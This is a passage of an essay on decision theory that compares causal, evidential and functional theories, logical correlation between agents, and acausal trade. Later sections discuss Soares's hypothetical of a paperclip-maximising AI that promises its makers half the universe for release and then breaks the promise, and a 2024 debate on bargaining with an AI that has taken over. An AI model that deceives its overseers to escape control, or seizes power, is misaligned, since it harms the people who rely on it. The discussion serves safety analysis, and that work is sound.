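Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal. His first objection concerns blackmail. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though he sometimes makes mistakes, and the man will never face a similar threat again. Under FDT, he should refuse because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man has already received the demand and can't change that.

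A commenter replies that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure costs $100,000, and he threatens everybody who would pay and a fraction *e* of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs $100,000 × *e* on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if *e* is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz answers that a blackmailer this reliable is possible, and that refusing him would still be wrong.

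Another defender suggests that the man can't be sure he is real. He might be the hypothetical person the blackmailer imagines when predicting the man's response, in which case refusing would prevent the threat. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do better than causal agents. Schwarz argues that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. A defender replies that this is the right comparison, because the situations where FDT agents lose are rare or impossible. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across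 a population. He prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but concedes he can't prove that his test is better.

In his strangest example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Let a childless life be worth 20 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and let *r* be the probability that his existence depended on FDT's answer. If FDT returns "have children", he gets 10. If it returns "don't", he gets 20 × (1 − *r*) on average. An FDT agent therefore has children whenever *r* is above one half, while a causal agent stays childless and gets 20.

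Defenders object that the father's choice was different, because his own existence wasn't at stake. If it had depended on his own father's choice, the same question would arise for every earlier generation. Schwarz replies that the son needs only some reason to believe the choices were the same, and that nobody has shown by a proper calculation that FDT avoids the result. The objection concerns *r*, which could be close to zero if the father had different incentives, because his choice then wasn't an output for the same input.

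Schwarz also worries about the impossible worlds that an FDT agent has to imagine, an open problem that FDT's defenders acknowledge. If FDT in fact returns "refuse", then supposing that it returns "accept" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In mathematical reasoning, everything follows from such a falsehood, including both that the account is empty and that it holds a million dollars. It is also unclear what happens to the rest of the function when one output changes. If its answers to other problems change too, an FDT agent might choose an act in one problem because of what a different act would achieve in another.

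Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who accepts, which is a possible state of affairs. This supposition would still apply to the case of a psychologist who had studied that agent. But it would weaken the case for the claim that a choice settles what happens in distant worlds, because a supposition about one agent's character needn't extend to strangers who run the same function.

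### Changing what agents care about

According to Schwarz, a designer who wants agents to cooperate or resist blackmail can change their values instead of their decision theory. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves 10 years. A selfish causal agent confesses. But if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, silence is never worse by her values, and it cuts their total from 10 years to 2 if her twin also stays silent. Likewise, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer refuses to pay, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone.

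Schwarz would choose a causal agent who cares about others if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems hardly ever arise. A defender of FDT objects that this confuses goals with strategies, and that a good decision theory should work for any goals. Even so, Schwarz's proposal suggests that success can follow from values more directly than the logical view allows. Two populations of causal agents could use the same decision procedure but differ greatly in how well they do, because only one cares about other people.

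A problem raised in the discussion is harder for causal theorists. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and normally reach the same conclusion, but there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have impaired one of them, in which case the plane should divert. A pilot's vote affects the result only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong. By causal reasoning, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, so all three would divert a plane that is almost certainly fine. Schwarz thinks they should vote to continue, as EDT recommends, and finds the case perplexing because it would be fairly easy to set up.

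### Why identify with an algorithm?

The logical view assumes that an agent should think of itself as a computation that may run in many places. A causal agent can instead think of itself as one body in one place, and regard an exact copy as somebody else who is similar. In a later comment on his essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni says it is far from obvious that the computational picture is better.

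An evidential agent also cooperates with its exact copy, and it can do so while believing that it is a single physical object. So although people often defend this picture by saying that such cooperation seems sensible, that doesn't settle the matter. Duplicates elsewhere don't settle it either. A reader can accept that an infinite universe may contain bodies that match hers atom for atom and still deny that any of them is her. An algorithm may just be a convenient description of what a physical system does with its inputs.

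The computational picture is most useful for an AI that can read its own source code. Such an AI could consider what would follow if its program returned a given output, even though it couldn't know every physical detail of the machine it runs on. This is a good reason to use the picture when designing such a system, but a weaker reason for people to adopt it, since nobody knows the source code of a human mind, if there is such a thing.

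### A causal agent that might be a simulation

A causal agent may take only one box if it isn't sure whether it is the real player or a simulated one. Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast by simulating the player, and the simulated player can't tell that it is simulated. Taking only box B causes the Predictor to fill that box if the agent is in the simulation, but loses the agent $1,000 if it is not.

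Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that a player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should expect taking one box to be worth $499,500 more. If the probability of being simulated is *s*, the advantage is

*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

This is positive whenever *s* is above about 0.1 per cent. The argument does require the simulated player to care how much money the real one receives.

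The Predictor might instead toss a coin, run the simulation on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. It is then right 75 per cent of the time. There is one player on heads and two on tails, the real one and the simulated one. If the player gives equal credence to all three, its probability of being simulated is one third. If it first divides its credence equally between heads and tails, the probability is one quarter. The player should take one box in either case.

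Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this approach extends. They describe each of the other parties by a function from the agent's probability of choosing an act to that party's probability of choosing it. They call a policy ratifiable if a causal agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. They prove that if the functions are differentiable and everyone randomises independently at each choice, the agent can assign itself probabilities of being the various parties that make the best policy ratifiable. They judge policies by the evidential standard, which is how well an agent could expect to do if it learned, before the game starts, that it follows the policy.

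This doesn't guarantee that a causal agent will find the best policy. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice, with no memory of the first waking during the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

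Cooper and colleagues model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea on each waking and follows the majority five times out of six. Counting herself and the six simulations equally, Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. Her best policy, which is ratifiable, is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, and it is worth about 2.19 to her. But two worse policies are also ratifiable. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36 per cent of the time is worth 1.68, the least of any policy she could follow.

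The approach can also fail outright if a small change in the agent's policy makes another party's behaviour change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes the best policy ratifiable. By reasonable they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

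Even where this approach leads to the same choice as FDT, it explains the choice differently. A causal player either affects the forecast or takes the boxes but doesn't know which, whereas an FDT agent treats one output as determining both. The approach therefore doesn't extend a causal agent's influence across a multiverse. If the agent has exact copies in a thousand separate worlds, it may be unsure which world it is in, but its act affects only that world.

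### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

In the third section's example of the copied prisoner, a causal agent would turn itself into a cooperator before it was copied, but not afterwards. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use such cases to test decision theories in *Understanding Trust*. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. A causal agent fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because before the forecast it would bind its later self to take only box B.

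An agent that chooses a complete policy in advance does better. Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as its payoff depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. They need stronger assumptions to show the same for an agent that chooses one response at a time. Suppose such an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, even though it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times.

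One of their proofs assumes that the agent can estimate how good its later choices will be, but not that it knows what they will be. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. So the results support choosing policies in advance, but only for idealised agents.

How much a causal agent gains by rewriting itself depends on when it does so. Suppose it first gets access to its own code on Tuesday. One perfect predictor scanned it on Monday, another will scan it on Wednesday, and the agent will play both predictors' games on Friday. On Tuesday, the agent changes its code so that it will take only box B in the second game, which wins it $1,000,000. It has no causal reason to change its choice in the first game, so it takes both boxes there and gets $1,000. An FDT agent would win $1,000,000 in each game.

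DiGiovanni argues that causal agents can get most of the practical benefits of other theories. A job candidate who resolves to be bold comes across as more confident, which has an ordinary causal effect on the interviewer. Causal agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate by running a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical and otherwise defects. He therefore sees no clear reason to expect competition to favour agents with acausal theories.

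A commenter objects that a causal agent that makes enough such commitments has in effect adopted a logical decision theory. DiGiovanni replies that the two still differ when a commitment can't causally influence how anyone else behaves. A causal agent then has no reason to make a commitment that requires a sacrifice. Agents in causally separate worlds can't influence one another at all, so a causal agent would never rewrite itself to cooperate with agents in those other worlds, however early it got access to its code.

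### A success rate that no agent controls

A causal theorist can accept almost all the figures that a defender of the logical view might cite. When predictors decided the outcome in 100 of the 1,000 worlds described earlier, FDT agents succeeded in 40 per cent of all the worlds, and causal agents with the same values succeeded in 30 per cent. The causal theorist can agree that the agents' procedures explain the difference. She can even agree that an engineer who set every agent's procedure before the predictors examined them should choose FDT, because that choice would cause the extra successes.

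None of the agents is in the engineer's position. When one of them decides whether to make an effort, the predictor in its world has already helped or not, and nothing it does will affect the other 999. The success rate is therefore like the accident rate among drivers who share the same habits. Their habits may explain that rate very well, but each driver can prevent only the accidents he or she would cause. This fits the ordinary view that people deserve credit for what they bring about.

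On the causal view, the rate at which agents of a certain kind succeed across worlds depends on their values, their procedure and the worlds they live in. An agent can use the rate to estimate its own chances, but it can't choose the rate. If effort causes success in 100 of the worlds, an agent in one of them can add 0.1 percentage points to the rate by trying. Trying adds nothing if success depends on a forecast the predictor has already made.

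## How far does logical correlation reach?

If a choice settles the output of a computation wherever it runs, its effect depends on how many agents run that computation. When predictors decided the outcome in 100 of 1,000 worlds, FDT agents raised their success rate from 30 to 40 per cent because every world contained the same procedure. If only a tenth of the worlds of each kind had contained it, the shared output would have added one percentage point. The evidential and logical views both require an estimate of the number of relevant agents, but they differ on what to count.

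In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, one participant objected that people treated logical correlations as easy to find. The participant said that nobody could calculate the correlation between two agents unless they were identical or easily proved equivalent, and that nobody even knew how to assign a probability to an open mathematical question such as whether P = NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

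Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal theory and had only attached a few simple logical inferences to causal graphs. He argued that people already reason this way with some success. Anyone who expects superintelligences in distant galaxies to pursue goals, rather than pick the alphabetically first option, is drawing conclusions about minds she has never observed. That makes some correlation at such distances plausible, but predicting that a distant mind has goals is much easier than predicting whether it will cooperate.

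Dai described a case in which extra computing power destroys a correlation. Two players with related but not identical procedures play a prisoner's dilemma, one after the other. An updateless second player can see the first player's move without updating on it, so the correlation survives. But if the second player has a faster computer, it can simulate the first player to find its move. It is then certain of that move, so it treats its own choice as unconnected to the first player's and defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

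### Supposing that a computation returns something else

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a computation returned an output that it may not in fact return. Some seem easy to assess. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that people can imagine how Internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and that this reasoning would still seem right after a proof that P doesn't equal NP. But such judgments face Schwarz's objection that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

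Their first attempt to make such claims precise uses a graph like Yudkowsky's, with a node for each algorithm. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the correct graph, the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and on chance. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

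The agent can do this calculation only if it already has the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to construct one. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a physical object, even if the algorithm were disguised or written in an unfamiliar programming language. It would also need a rule for how a change at one node affects the others. An algorithm that refers to the agent's choice obviously changes with that choice, but there is no rule for an algorithm that merely tends to agree with the agent, or for a person who acts on a rough model of the agent. Most of the relevant agents in a multiverse would be of these last two kinds.

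The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The agent's algorithm and its environment are both programs, and the environment contains the agent. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches act by act for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the outcome follows if the agent's algorithm returns that act. It chooses the first act for which it finds such a proof.

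Against an identical opponent, the procedure starts with the payoff of 3 and finds no proof that either act yields it. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields that payoff, and cooperates. It doesn't need to locate the agent's copies, because a proof about the whole environment covers them however they are written.

Deciding whether a proof exists can require an endless search, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. They are more troubled by environments that involve chance, where there may be no proof that an act leads to any particular outcome. The method can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and that High, Med and Low would have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Because the program provably never returns "Med", the statement "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3" is true only because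 its first half is false. A procedure that considers Med before High will therefore recommend Med.

This failure disappears when the procedure analyses itself. If it could prove that it would not take some act, it could also prove that the act led to the best outcome, which would normally make it take the act. But to find out how far its correlations extend, an agent has to analyse other algorithms, and this protection doesn't apply to them. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether a satisfactory general method exists.

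### From exact copies to near copies

An agent can still calculate what to do if somebody gives it the strength of a correlation. Take the exact twins' payoffs again: 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation. These payoffs have the order that defines the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent's choice matches one's own, whichever choice that is. The conditional expectations are

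- cooperate: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperation is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Against an 80 per cent match, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for defecting. At 70 per cent, defecting is slightly better, with 2.2 compared with 2.1 for cooperating.

An evidential agent reads *p* as a conditional probability, so a match due to a shared upbringing counts as much as one due to a shared computation. On the logical view, *p* must describe what the other agent would do if the agent's own decision function returned a different output. Suppose the other agent runs the same function with probability 3/7 and otherwise tosses a coin. In seven typical encounters, three are with agents running the same function and four are with coin-tossers, two of whom match by luck. The choices match in five of the seven,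 but only three of those matches depend on the agent's function. Both views put the agent exactly at the break-even point. They would disagree if the two lucky matches came instead from a common cause that influences both agents.

Frequent agreement alone isn't enough to justify cooperating on either view. If nine people in ten cooperate whatever anyone else does, two people picked at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. But each expects 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating, because her own choice is no evidence about the other person's. The threshold of 5/7 applies only if *p* is the chance of a match both when she cooperates and when she defects.

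### The tickle defence

The tickle defence is the evidential reply to the smoking lesion. It holds that a smoker who has noticed her craving (the "tickle") learns nothing more about whether she has the lesion by giving in to it. The same reasoning can remove a reason to cooperate.

Suppose two sisters always share a temperament. In half of such pairs, both are trusting and each has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. In the other half, both are wary and each has a 10 per cent chance. A sister who doesn't know her temperament should expect an 82 per cent chance that the other will choose as she does, so on EDT she should cooperate. If she learns that she is trusting, she should expect a 90 per cent chance that the other will cooperate whatever she does, so she should defect, for an expected payoff of 4.6 rather than 2.7. If she learns that she is wary, she should still defect, for 1.4 rather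 than 0.3. On the logical view, this correlation never gave her a reason to cooperate, because temperament influences each sister separately and neither choice depends on the other's decision function.

The tickle defence works less well against correlations between exact copies. An agent can know all its motives and still not know what it will conclude from them, like the observer who had inspected every transistor in two calculators but hadn't done the multiplication. Until the agent decides, its choice is still evidence about what its copy will choose. The defence therefore most weakens the already weak correlations between agents who share general tendencies, which are the ones that would make the group large.

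In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden concludes that agents shouldn't use their own choices, or anything those choices cause, when they estimate correlations. He measures one agent's influence on another by how much the first agent's choice changes the probability that the second makes the corresponding choice. If Alice takes her own choice as given when she calculates Carol's influence on her, the answer is always zero, because a choice that is already known has the same probability whatever Carol does.

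### When an evidential agent looks for evidence

Other information can be worth paying for. Finnveden assumes that agents can't observe or predict one another's choices, and that their choices correlate only because they may be following similar algorithms. In his simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, which is worthwhile if their influence on each other is above one third. A test will show whether their influence is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two results are equally likely, paying without the test loses 10 cents on average, while paying only after a result of 0.5 gains 25 cents, so they should both take the test if it costs less than 25 cents.

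When influence runs in only one direction, agents can, strangely, do best by helping those who can influence them. Suppose Alice thinks she can influence Bob, Bob thinks he can influence Carol, and Carol thinks she can influence Alice. Each can send $3 to either of the others at a cost of $1. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol instead, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice. With an influence of 0.5, she gains 50 cents on average. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol.

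Now suppose each link is either complete or absent, with equal probability, and a 10-cent test reveals which. If Alice tests her influence on Bob and pays only when it exists, Bob will probably test his own influence on Carol and pay only half the time, so Alice's expected gain falls to 15 cents. If she instead tests Carol's influence on her, she gains 90 cents, because Bob will test Alice's influence on him and always pay when it exists. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

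The group of correlated agents can also change over time. When an evidential agent builds a successor, it wants the successor to help those who were correlated with the original agent at the time. If the successor is correlated only with other agents' successors, the original agent has no reason to let it make sacrifices for them.

Finnveden suggests that in such a test Alice might learn which of several known algorithms Bob runs, or she might think harder about information she already has and conclude that she and Bob are more alike than she had supposed. The second case is much harder to describe with ordinary probabilities, because Alice would be learning about logic or philosophy rather than about Bob.

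### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983, Hofstadter tested his friends' reasoning with the game that Oesterheld later adapted. Hofstadter (1985) recounts in *Metamagical Themas* that he wrote to 20 of them and asked each for a single letter, C or D, as their move against each of the other 19. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, as above, so everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them not to consult one another and to aim only to maximise their own winnings.

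He hoped they would treat the question like an arithmetic problem. Two children in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone determines the answer to the letter, all rational players will send the same reply, so each should choose the reply that is best when everyone sends it.

Fourteen players defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Several defectors gave the causal argument that their choice couldn't affect anybody else's. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports hadn't reasoned as he hoped either. One tossed a coin, one thought he would feel better about cooperating, and one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

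One player, Scott Buresh, used his own inclinations as evidence about the others. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time and inferred that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. But he saw no link between his final choice and theirs, so he treated that number as fixed and defected.

His case shows why the size of the like-minded group matters. Suppose a player expects *m* of the other 19 to choose as she does, *c* of the rest to cooperate regardless, and everyone else to defect. Cooperating pays her 3(*m* + *c*) and defecting pays 19 + 4*c*, so she should cooperate only if 3*m* is more than 19 + *c*. If six would cooperate regardless, she needs at least nine like-minded players. Judging by the reasons Hofstadter collected, she would probably have had none.

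Hofstadter thought a clearer letter would have helped. But his argument assumes that rational people must reach one answer, and his correspondents disagreed about which answer was rational. Twenty letters to friends can't show how often people in general reason alike, but they are evidence against the idea that intelligence and a shared problem are enough to make people do so.

### Programs that respond to similarity

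Computer scientists have proved more definite results by specifying what agents know about one another. A program that cooperates only with identical code will defect if the other program's code is worded even slightly differently. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues instead designed programs that look for proofs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two programs of this type will cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, as long as each can read the other's code and has enough time to find the proof.

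*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) gives the agents much less information. Two people each submit a policy to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each policy receives only one number, indicating how different the two policies are. In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each policy cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

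If both people choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9. The gap between their thresholds is then 0.1, so her policy defects 20 per cent of the time and her opponent's 10 per cent. She gains 0.2 from her own defections and loses 0.3 from her opponent's, so she has no reason to make the change. But if both policies always defect, neither person has a reason to change her policy either.

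Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the other tried to minimize her payoff. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. To rule those out, they assume a symmetric game in which each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. They also assume that the measure treats the players alike, never rates different policies as closer than copies, and gives little information about policies that are far apart. If some equilibrium is then better than all the others, it pays both players equally.

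Neural networks trained on a more complicated version of the game almost always ended up defecting. But when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. So agents may not find a cooperative equilibrium even where one exists.

A causal theorist can accept all of this. The people who submit the policies affect the number that their opponent's policy receives, so cooperating benefits them for an ordinary causal reason. Agents in separate worlds receive no such number and can't read one another's code, so these proofs don't extend to them.

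*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that needs no such signal between agents. If one agent changed its strategy, another would make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its original strategy. When *b* is 0, this gives the standard Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone. When *b* is 1, the other agents are exact copies. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium once *b* is above one half.

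With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two defectors have a reason to switch to cooperating once *b* is above one third, and two cooperators have a reason to keep cooperating once *b* reaches one half. Both thresholds are well below 5/7 because an agent that doesn't follow a change keeps its old strategy instead of doing the opposite. An estimate of similarity is therefore of little use without an account of what dissimilar agents do.

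For a symmetric game with *n* players, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n* − 1) of a player's range of payoffs. When *b* is 0.99, this bound is 1 per cent for two players but 63 per cent for 100. The actual shortfall can be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak in large groups unless the agents are almost identical. For intermediate values of *b*, some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Kundu and colleagues add that the definition assumes some evidential reasoning, since a causal agent would defect at any value of *b*.

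### Agents that don't respond

Soares (2022) argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that it is a mistake to infer from results like these, as people sometimes do, that agents who follow TDT or its successors will be kind to one another and perhaps to everyone else. Such an agent cooperates only when the other party's action depends on its own. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if they are already full regardless of any prediction, and it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

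Soares allows one exception, in which an agent should cooperate even with rocks. Suppose 10 per cent of opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 per game. An agent that would defect against rocks gets 5 in a tenth of its games and 1 in the others, an average of 1.4. Soares thinks that few agents in the real world would punish others in this way, especially if agents are counted by the resources they control.

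His main example is an AI that wants only paperclips and might promise its makers half the universe if they release it. They can't read its mind well enough to know whether it will keep the promise, and they would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same. Their decision therefore doesn't depend on what the AI will do later, so it gets more paperclips by breaking the promise and keeping the whole universe. It could follow FDT perfectly and still have no reason to treat its makers as correlated agents.

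The main reply in the discussion of his essay is that humans might need only a tiny share of the AI's resources. One commenter agrees that the AI wouldn't give up half the universe but thinks it could well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Another suggests that in quantum branches where humans had built an AI that shared their values, they could make some paperclips in return.

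Soares had already argued that even a single star system would be worth a great deal to such an AI. To justify keeping it, the AI would have to be so sure that its makers' decision hadn't depended on its own that its chance of being wrong was comparable to that of 75 coin tosses all landing heads. He thinks a superintelligence could be that sure. One response to the suggestion about other branches is that the survivors there would have many different AIs to give resources to, and could use those resources themselves instead. How much they would offer depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for them, and the commenters disagree about this.

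The reply doesn't refute Soares's condition. The survivors in other branches would have to make their payment depend on what the AI does, and the AI would have to be able to tell that they had done so. By his argument, correlated groups include only agents that respond this way, which may exclude most of the people an agent would like to include.

### Finding the size of the group

To measure a correlated group, a researcher would have to change how one agent decides and find out which other agents' choices would change with it. Counting how often agents agree would include those who agree only by coincidence or because they share a temperament. If the agents were programs, she could at least run the same decision function on many problems, alter it in one place and see which other programs still matched. She would still need a theory of logical counterfactuals to say whether a program that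 only resembled the original should change too.

Experiments by Kundu and colleagues suggest that agents' own judgments of similarity are a poor substitute. The researchers gave nine language models a score for how similar their opponent was, taking ten samples at each score. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. But when they were told that the score came from die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models tested recognised the score as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated at 100 per cent. The models also judged one another to be very similar after reading their reasoning on a difficult exam, although their answers often differed.

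Nobody can run such tests on agents in other worlds, so an estimate for them has to come from the variety of decision procedures on Earth and from theories about which procedures evolution and engineers tend to produce. Small differences in the estimate matter. The Evidentialist's Wager needed about 1,025 other agents if one agent's choice raised the probability that each of them would choose the same way by one percentage point. It would need about 10,250 if the increase were only a tenth of a point. Any agents who tended to choose the opposite way would raise the number further.

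## Is success fixed by the agent or by luck?

Even an exact count of correlated agents wouldn't show how their successes are spread across worlds. If 1,000 agents each have a 50 per cent chance of success, about 500 might succeed, or all, or none. Which of these to expect depends on what the agents are uncertain about.

### A digit of pi and a quantum coin

Suppose a woman bets $100 at even odds that a certain digit of pi is even. She doesn't know the digit and can't look it up, so she is 50 per cent confident of winning. She also bets $100 on one of two equally likely results of a quantum event. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, she wins the quantum bet in branches with half the total weight and loses it in the rest. But pi has the same digits in every branch, so she wins the pi bet in all of them or in none.

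She is equally confident about both bets and values them equally. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, because enough calculation would remove it. Other facts that are settled before the branches separate, such as whether a drug works, behave the same way.

Most real uncertainty is a mixture. Let *s* be the share of branches, by weight, in which a project succeeds. Somebody who doesn't know *s* should be as confident of success as the average of its possible values, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Very different beliefs about *s* can therefore produce the same 50 per cent:

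| What she believes about *s* | Confidence of success | Share of branches she should expect to succeed if her own project fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly one half | 50% | 50% |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 50% | 33% |
| It is either one in a million or all but one in a million, with equal probability | 50% | 0.0002% |

The last column differs because her failure is evidence about *s*. She calculates it by multiplying the probability of each possible value of *s* by 1 − *s*, her chance of failing if that value is correct, and then taking the new average.

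The same distinction matters in the earlier example of 1,000 worlds, in which agents who tried succeeded in 40 per cent. Suppose instead that a settled fact makes all the worlds alike. There is a 30 per cent chance that the project succeeds whatever the agents do, a 60 per cent chance that it fails whatever they do, and a 10 per cent chance that it depends on their effort. Trying is worth as much to each agent as before, so they still try. But they have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in every world and a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in none, so their success rate across the worlds can no longer be 40 per cent.

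### Paying for the branches that fail

This distinction was central to a 2024 debate about whether people who have solved the alignment problem (building an AI that does what they want) could reward an AI that has taken over in another branch for sparing the people there. The branches cannot communicate, so each side would have to act on a prediction of what the other would do.

Soares had criticised several versions of this idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replied that he had not answered the strongest one. In that version, a humanity that survives runs convincing simulations of societies that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI takes over and leaves people free on Earth, the survivors give it 10 real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer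 to run on. An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is in such a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare the Earth if the probability of being simulated is above 1 in 11.

Soares thought the simulations were unnecessary, because an AI that cares about the world outside its own experience has no reason to care how many simulated copies of it there are. It cares how much the survivors will offer and how much weight their branches have. He accepted the basic calculation: if humans survive in 1/*X* of reality and offer 1/*Y* of their universe, their offer is worth having as long as 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than the AI gives up by keeping people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, largely agreed with Matolcsi about the trade but, like Soares, thought that an AI with a sensible decision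 theory wouldn't need the simulations.

The main dispute was about *X*. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares warned that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that 20 per cent of branches succeed. He guessed that the result was "grossly overdetermined", meaning that almost all branches from the present would end the same way.

### What 2^−75 measures

Soares illustrated the problem with a case in which survival depends on 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. The survivors' branches would have 2^−75 of the weight, or about 1 part in 3.8 × 10^22. If the value the AI places on matter is proportional to the amount, survivors could trade away everything they had and barely get one star for the people in the other branches.

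Matolcsi took 2^−75 for an estimate of humanity's chances and found it absurdly low. Soares explained that it was the point at which trading away a whole universe gets a single star, and that he hadn't got it by estimating how close humanity was to success. His actual guess was that if a population fails, the branches in which the same people survive probably have far less weight than 2^−75.

A star may be too small an offer, however, because Matolcsi acknowledges that sparing people could delay the AI's expansion into space. He cites Ord's calculation that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe moves out of reach each year. If alien civilisations are expanding too, he thinks a year's delay could lose the AI up to one hundred-millionth. Suppose survivors offer a ten-millionth of their resources, which he thinks they could spare. Their branches would then need at least 1/500 as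 much weight as the doomed branches to make up for a year's delay at Ord's figure, and 1/10 as much at the higher one. So the trade could fail even if Soares was far too pessimistic. Matolcsi concedes that it becomes difficult if only one branch in a billion survives.

### Moving the branching point back

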